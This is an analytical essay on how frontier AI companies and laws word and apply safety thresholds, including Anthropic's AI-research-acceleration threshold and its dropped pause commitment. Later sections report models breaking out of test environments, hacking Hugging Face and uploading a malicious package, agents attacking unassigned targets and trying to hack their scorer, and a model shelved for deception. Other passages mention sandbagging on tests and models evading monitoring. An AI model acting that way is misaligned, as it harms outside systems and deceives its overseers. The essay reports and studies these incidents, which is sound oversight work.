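Anthropic's own experts draft the assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

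If a model crosses the novel weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The policy also describes stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to taking them alone. Earlier versions were worded more strictly. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, they committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

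Version 3.4 still has commitments to delay, but these depend on what competitors are doing. One applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Someone therefore has to assess both Anthropic's own model and its rivals' secret projects before this commitment can take effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a commitment applies.

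Some deadlines also depend on a judgement. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any it has already analysed. If the company never makes that determination, the 30 days never start. At a nuclear plant, the 15 minutes for classifying an emergency start when the readings show one, so staff who never look at the readings still miss the deadline.

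The main triggers in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is partly a risk threshold, because assessors have to estimate the harm as well as the model's ability. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for dangers that are significant but less than severe.

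Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to catch models before they reach a critical level. A threshold should be low enough that no model will get from there to the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan.

Google DeepMind's framework gives no values for its alert thresholds, and it allows them to draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test scores. A threshold based only on a test score would be much like NEWS2, which is also a computed score. The response plan can also include changing the alert threshold if the risk seems acceptable and the model still seems far from the critical level. That may be sensible, as it often is when a doctor adjusts a patient's limits, but it would reduce the number of alerts on record.

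One of Google DeepMind's tracked levels is vaguely worded, but it makes doubt a reason to act. A model reaches this level if it can reason and hide its actions well enough that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two levels of threshold, High and Critical. The company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At a Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

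Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this threshold as vague and points out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. A team that relied on the more specific part of the wording and looked only for automation could therefore miss the danger.

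In August 2026, OpenAI applied its framework cautiously, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model.

### Events that the law makes companies report

Some laws and codes use events as triggers instead of abilities. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

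The law lists four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury. The second is a developer losing control of a model, again resulting in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which can occur before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

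The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Companies that sign it have 2 days to send a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, and 10 days for a death. They have 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

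These triggers are much easier to check than "high risk". Investigators can usually establish that someone died or a file was stolen, although people may argue about whether the model caused the death. But most of these triggers fire after the harm, as capital-ratio triggers did for many banks. They also require only a report, which is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a launch, so good compliance with them wouldn't show that companies act on their capability thresholds.

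The table puts the same questions to each trigger.

| Trigger | What someone must establish | Who decides | Judgement needed | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Developer, then the Commission | Little | Notify the Commission; take on extra duties | Two weeks to notify |
| Novel weapons (Anthropic) | Model can replace very scarce specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A great deal | Extend protections; advise policymakers | No set number of days |
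| Doubled rate of AI progress (Anthropic) | Rate, baseline and cause of progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A great deal | Security projects, close monitoring of AI development, externally reviewed reports | Reports every 3–6 months |
| High capability (OpenAI) | Model fits a written description | Leadership, with expert advice | A great deal | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Before deployment |
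| Alert threshold (Google) | Test results, expert views or other information | Google | Depends on unpublished details | Assess how near the critical level is; plan a response | No set number of days |
| Critical level for weapons (Google) | Model would add severe expected harm | An internal governance body | A great deal | Safeguards and a written safety case | Before external deployment, with some exceptions |
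| Serious incident (EU Code) | Serious harm and the model's part in it | Developer | Some, mainly about cause | Report to the authorities | 2 to 15 days |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | One of four listed events | Developer | Little to a great deal | Report to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

Triggers that could delay a product take the most judgement to apply, while those that require a notice or a report take the least. This is reasonable because a mistaken report does little damage and a mistaken delay could be very expensive. But it also means that the wording is vaguest in the triggers where a company gains most from ambiguity about whether they have been met.

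### Twice as fast as what

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks like an exception because it contains a number. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way to meet it is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, if automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

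To apply the second test, somebody first has to choose an index of progress. Anthropic explains doubling with an example in which a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and makes algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. An index of test scores might rise by less than twice its usual amount in the same year, because the models had already answered nearly all the questions.

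The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose an index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI began to help, but by 12 a year during the fastest three generations. A rise of 22 points this year would be 2.2 times the average but only 1.8 times the fastest rate. Someone also has to decide when AI's help became "significant". If the baseline includes years when AI was already speeding up research, the current rate will look less unusual than it is.

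The cause is the hardest to establish. The table shows three ways to get an 81-fold increase over Anthropic's normal year.

| | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| Extra progress from more chips | 27× | 3× | 81× |
| Extra progress from better algorithms | 3× | 27× | 81× |
| Some of each | 9× | 9× | 81× |

Progress is twice as fast as normal in all three years. In the first, the company bought many more chips, and a speedup from that wouldn't count. In the second, either AI or a larger research staff may have found the better algorithms. Anthropic requires only that automation be a "plausible" explanation, which is easier to meet than a requirement for proof, but someone still has to decide what is plausible.

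METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much room for interpretation these choices leave. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to the company's data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls in the middle of that interval. METR also found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

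Estimates of the speed-up also depend on which models they include. Mowshowitz describes one that rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models were added. An outsider who could test only public models would therefore have seen slower progress than the company did.

Because the wording includes "or expect", the trigger can also fire before anyone observes a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. However, a forecast is harder for an outsider to check than a measurement.

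Anthropic has had to keep clarifying its threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress. In April 2026, it specified that progress must double, not just researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In July, it excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might be no faster than before. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

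Other companies' versions have the same problem. Google DeepMind's equivalent requires AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is easier to check because people can measure how long a generation took, but they still have to agree on what counts as a generation and as equivalent progress.

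### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a METR review of 12 companies' policies, records which elements each policy contains. All 12 had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Nine specified how often to evaluate models, 8 had conditions for halting development, and 7 covered capability elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out a model's full ability during tests. This method shows which elements are missing, but it counts a vague condition the same as a precise one.

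In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

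These low scores fairly describe how little the documents commit companies to. But they are based only on written policies, so they can't show whether a company that scores 35% is more likely to act than one that scores 8%. The scoring is also based on the assumption that numerical limits are desirable. Koessler and colleagues' doubts about risk estimates are a reason to be careful with that assumption. A company could raise its score by publishing a limit on a risk that nobody can measure.

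*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review named after the framework it assesses, judges the latest version an improvement, particularly because of the new tracked levels. Its main criticisms are that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. More precise wording would fix only part of that, because Google would still decide whether its own description had been met.

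Another proposal is to watch for the earlier, simpler abilities that lead to a dangerous one. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these "precursory capabilities" and proposes that developers share information with government AI safety institutes as their models acquire them. For example, a model might have to be able to plan a laboratory procedure before it could guide someone through making a weapon. Testers could check for that ability directly, and sharing the result would be a small enough burden that a false alarm would do little harm.

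Anthropic's first policy included this sort of trigger, a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic adopted it while still working out what the real threats were. In 2024, it replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that such abilities would call for stricter safeguards. The original threshold was probably too strict, but a developer can argue this about any precursor, since a precursor is by definition not the dangerous ability. A developer has less reason to argue this when the precursor triggers only a modest action.

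### The dispute over flexible wording

Companies defend flexible wording mainly by arguing that the science is immature. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Google DeepMind similarly expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", because methods for assessing AI risk are still developing.

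The argument is strongest for tests, because a company that had promised in 2023 to act on a certain score on a list of biology questions might by now be reacting to a test that nearly every model passes. A fixed test is also easier for a developer to game, and a model might learn to underperform on it. Karnofsky adds that if companies had first researched every threshold thoroughly, they would have had to wait years to publish anything.

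However, flexibility makes it hard to tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and would like independent bodies to decide whether a developer's case is adequate. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable new models without first settling whether they had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because publishing the reports no longer depends on the disputed judgement.

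Precise requirements are also easier to audit. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations 3 days after the three-month deadline. Anyone could have found this by checking the dates, but the same check couldn't show that a company was 3 days late in judging that its model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months, partly because frequent rounds had left staff with less time to improve the tests. That may well have been a reasonable change.

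Frequent revisions add to the problem. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, changing the AI research threshold twice after the February rewrite and the novel weapons threshold once. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that detailed statements have replaced simple ones, and criticises the possibility that companies will redefine a threshold once they have technically crossed it. More detail normally makes a trigger more like a rule, but a company that adds it when its models are already near the threshold is partly deciding its own current case, which is the weakness Kaplow associates with standards.

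Anthropic publishes each change to its thresholds and usually explains it, so outsiders can see the change and debate the reason. They can't do this with Google's alert thresholds, because the values are private. Google could protect its tests from gaming and still hold itself to its thresholds by giving the values to an outside auditor before it trains a model and promising to report any later change.

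## What AI companies did when thresholds came near or were crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic had to apply a loosely worded threshold to a finished model. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Staff couldn't show that the new model, Claude Opus 4, was that capable, but they couldn't rule it out. Anthropic launched the model with the ASL-3 safeguards in place anyway.

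### Acting without proof

Anthropic later described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish, so the results describe an older model.

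Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision to adopt ASL-3. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic considered the burden on its operations reasonable.

Two competitors soon made similar decisions. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability when it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and took extra precautions while it assessed the model further. OpenAI reasoned the same way in August 2026, when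 it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

These companies treated doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed as a reason to act, and that default may have mattered more than the thresholds' wording. But the safeguards they adopted in 2025 still let them launch their products, so they had little reason to use vague thresholds as an excuse for doing nothing. Those decisions don't show what a company would do if acting meant cancelling a launch.

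Activating safeguards also does not guarantee that they work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The gap affected protection against the more familiar chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk, though not above "low". An auditor who checked only whether the company had activated ASL-3 would have missed the gap.

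### The end of the pause commitment

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level before its safeguards did. That would have been a much harder test, but it never happened while the promise was in force. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise.

Anthropic said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but staff often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. This was enough reason for the company to add its own safeguards, but a weak argument for asking competitors and governments to act. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The old policy left the safeguards for higher levels mostly undefined, and one company might be unable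 to achieve them alone. A report by RAND, a research organisation, describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead it separated what it would do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also began to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and promised to grade its progress publicly. Its announcement covers all this but never mentions the pause commitment.

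Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the rewrite as a correction of design flaws. He argued that the old policy distorted risk assessment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to do something ruinous or impossible, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Rigid commitments, he said, can also require safeguards that looked right in 2023 but are no longer the best way to reduce risk.

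Another problem is that a company may be unable to prove either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Suppose a company must pause unless it can rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, and experts think there is a 30% chance that it has. If good studies take longer than building the next model, the experts' estimate might still be 30% when the model is obsolete. A company that paused alone for that long could fall behind less careful rivals without having shown anyone that the danger was real.

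Many people outside Anthropic had read the policy as binding. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had compared it to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the details but keep the obligation to stop. Some argued that the promise had never been a commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time and so a pause always depended on whether its leaders still wanted one.

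Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. In the 2024 paper that set out the sample commitment, he had already suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful rivals were about to overtake them. He also said that such commitments had always been meant mainly to lead to regulation, which hadn't followed.

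The argument about distorted assessments is the strongest part of Karnofsky's case, and it fits the theory that people use doubt as an excuse. But instead of dropping the expensive action, Anthropic could have kept it and given the assessment to outsiders who had nothing to lose from the result. The critics have good reason to feel misled, though they can't show that Anthropic would ever have had to pause. An auditor looking for missed triggers would find none, because Anthropic changed the trigger before it was met.

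### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic suggested that it was still below its threshold for automated AI research, and in November it declared the threshold met. The threshold is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of progress, which might seem harder to reinterpret because it contains a number.

In its public Risk Report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered on August 14, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

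METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its central estimate but omitted its uncertainty about whether it had crossed the threshold. In May 2025, similar uncertainty about biology had been enough for Anthropic to act.

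The omission may have done little harm. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give an early warning.

METR also carried out its own investigation, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let METR interview researchers, but METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. METR's estimate of a rough doubling, which most of the team shared, applied to well-specified tasks. One piece of evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

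Others got different numbers from the same material. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum posts, fitted the index with a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a steeper trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the speed-up AI had caused. METR had put AI's share at about 80%, and 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

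| Measure | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator in the private August report, by METR's calculation | 1.97 | – |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| AECI, with other assumptions about task difficulty | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, trend after a sudden jump | 1.63 | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3–3 |
| Part of that judgement due to AI | About 1.7 | – |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speed | About 12 | – |

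The range for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have found a defensible analysis that put it there.

The staff's estimate of 12 is more consistent with a doubling than it looks, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them, so to double the overall rate of progress through better algorithms alone, researchers must find them perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If finding them depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by 4 to 9 times (the squares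 of 2 and 3). Better algorithms also get harder to find, which Cotra thinks raises the figure to about 10. A threshold based on researchers' speed would probably have been crossed much earlier than one based on progress.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Brinsa reports, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

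Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and in a filing in the first week of November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had seen only the public evidence, thought it already had. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

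If the July models had crossed the line, the declaration came almost four months late. The threshold's wording hadn't changed, so it can't explain why Anthropic changed its answer. Newer models or METR's findings may have persuaded it. Anthropic must have seen those findings before publication because it had the right to redact them. A company selling shares also has a strong legal reason to disclose known risks. Any of these could have influenced Anthropic more than the number 2 did.

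Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to carry out security projects, monitor its AI development closely and have outsiders review its regular risk reports. It didn't require a pause. Anthropic was already doing some of this work. It had published risk reports in February and August, and METR had reviewed parts of both, so the declaration mainly made an existing practice mandatory.

Both sides of the February dispute could find support here. Karnofsky could point out that Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, and might not have done so if this had triggered an automatic pause. The critics could reply that the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

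### Delays that no capability threshold required

Some of the most drastic decisions of 2026 had other causes. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

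The High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was how it tended to behave. OpenAI evidently had some internal standard for behavior, but without its wording, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or managers judged the results not good enough. Either way, the company held back a product that was nearly ready, which was a bigger sacrifice than adding classifiers.

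Another set of events closely resembled the situation in the invented rule, where a model contacts a computer outside its test environment. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to dprkay, OpenAI's own infrastructure was also breached on 19 July during an evaluation of hacking skills.

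Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

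A model entering an outside system does not by itself trigger any of the main capability thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. California's reporting law comes closer to covering such an event, but it covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and deception only when the model deceives its developer. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might apply to some of the incidents, depending on how serious a breach must be to count.

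It would have been easy to write a rule to stop a test at the first outside contact, but the rule would have needed software to monitor the network, because staff who believed the models were cut off from the internet had no reason to check for outside contact.

The Hugging Face attack did influence at least one executive at another company. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, attributes Amodei's change of mind to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to the attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program scoring them.

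Establishing that research is accelerating takes months of analysis, but anyone can understand a break-in from a one-sentence description. That may be why an incident at a competitor had so much influence even though no rule required Anthropic to respond. Still, Amodei was also worried about the acceleration, and calling for a slowdown in an essay is different from slowing down.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January.

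News reports differ on what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay about pretraining, the initial stage of training, which Anthropic postponed from November to January. Delaying pretraining wouldn't by itself stop a company from releasing models it had already trained.

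Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. This works like a trigger with a cautious default, since doubt in January would prolong the delay. But Anthropic set the standard and will also judge whether the standard has been met.

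Amodei attributed the delay to this new standard, not to the research threshold that Anthropic had declared met 20 days earlier. The delay seems to have been voluntary, because the company's written commitment to delay probably didn't apply. That commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

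It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. If its models are improving twice as fast as they used to, six weeks now brings as much progress as 12 weeks did, which is a lot in a race this close. But the company could keep selling its existing models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so six weeks without any sales would have cost nearly $8 billion.

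Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although other news may have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. Anyone with access to the company's logs could check whether it had waited 14 days, but someone would still have to judge which models are powerful enough to need the wait.

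*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Like the training delay, this shows that a company can make a real sacrifice when its leaders judge it right, but not that it would do so to follow a written rule they disagreed with.

Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is similar to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but a law would also bind its competitors.

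### Signs that passed without a rule

Some critics apply the if-then idea retroactively. If somebody had asked AI researchers in 2020 which observable signs should make companies stop, many would probably have named a model that breaks into other organisations' computers, or AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Both have now happened, and companies are still building more powerful models. The critics conclude that the companies should act as if they had signed an if-then commitment in 2020, and stop until researchers agree on adequate safeguards.

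The argument has some force against anyone who says it is too early to act but the right moment will be obvious. People can get used to each new sign and raise the threshold they had in mind. Writing the threshold down in advance is meant to prevent this.

But the companies hadn't signed anything in 2020, and a list drawn up afterwards is easy to bias towards signs that have already appeared. Even a list drawn up honestly would probably produce false alarms. If it had 20 signs, each with an independent 10% chance of appearing without serious danger, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's abandoned threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without help is a real example of a false alarm.

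After the signs of 2026, companies disclosed incidents, shelved a model and delayed another, though the critics would call this far too little.

The retroactive argument is weak evidence about wording. An observation that nobody has written into a rule comes with no required action, deadline or person responsible. Companies carried on after such events, which shows that a sign being observable isn't enough to stop development, but not how companies would respond to the same events if they had promised in advance to act on them.

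### The cases nobody has reported

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions is what companies chose to disclose. Ball quotes Amodei admitting this about Anthropic's model cards and risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Outside reviewers can correct some of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its models were used, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. Later that year, METR found roughly this happening at Anthropic.

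Other reviews had less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it redacted nothing. If a company did block a review, the public might never find out.

There are also very few cases. If the precautionary decisions at three companies in 2025, OpenAI's in August 2026 and Anthropic's declaration in November all count as acting on a trigger, then companies acted in five cases out of five. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the action rate would run from about 48% to 100%. The sample is far from random, because the companies themselves announced all five cases.

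There is no public record of how often a model met a threshold without anyone noticing, or how often staff raised the question and managers didn't pursue it. Outsiders know about the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers only because the company found and disclosed it. Evaluators with the same access as employees could look for other lapses. Anthropic has begun to work with some, but the public will learn what they find only if the company doesn't redact it.
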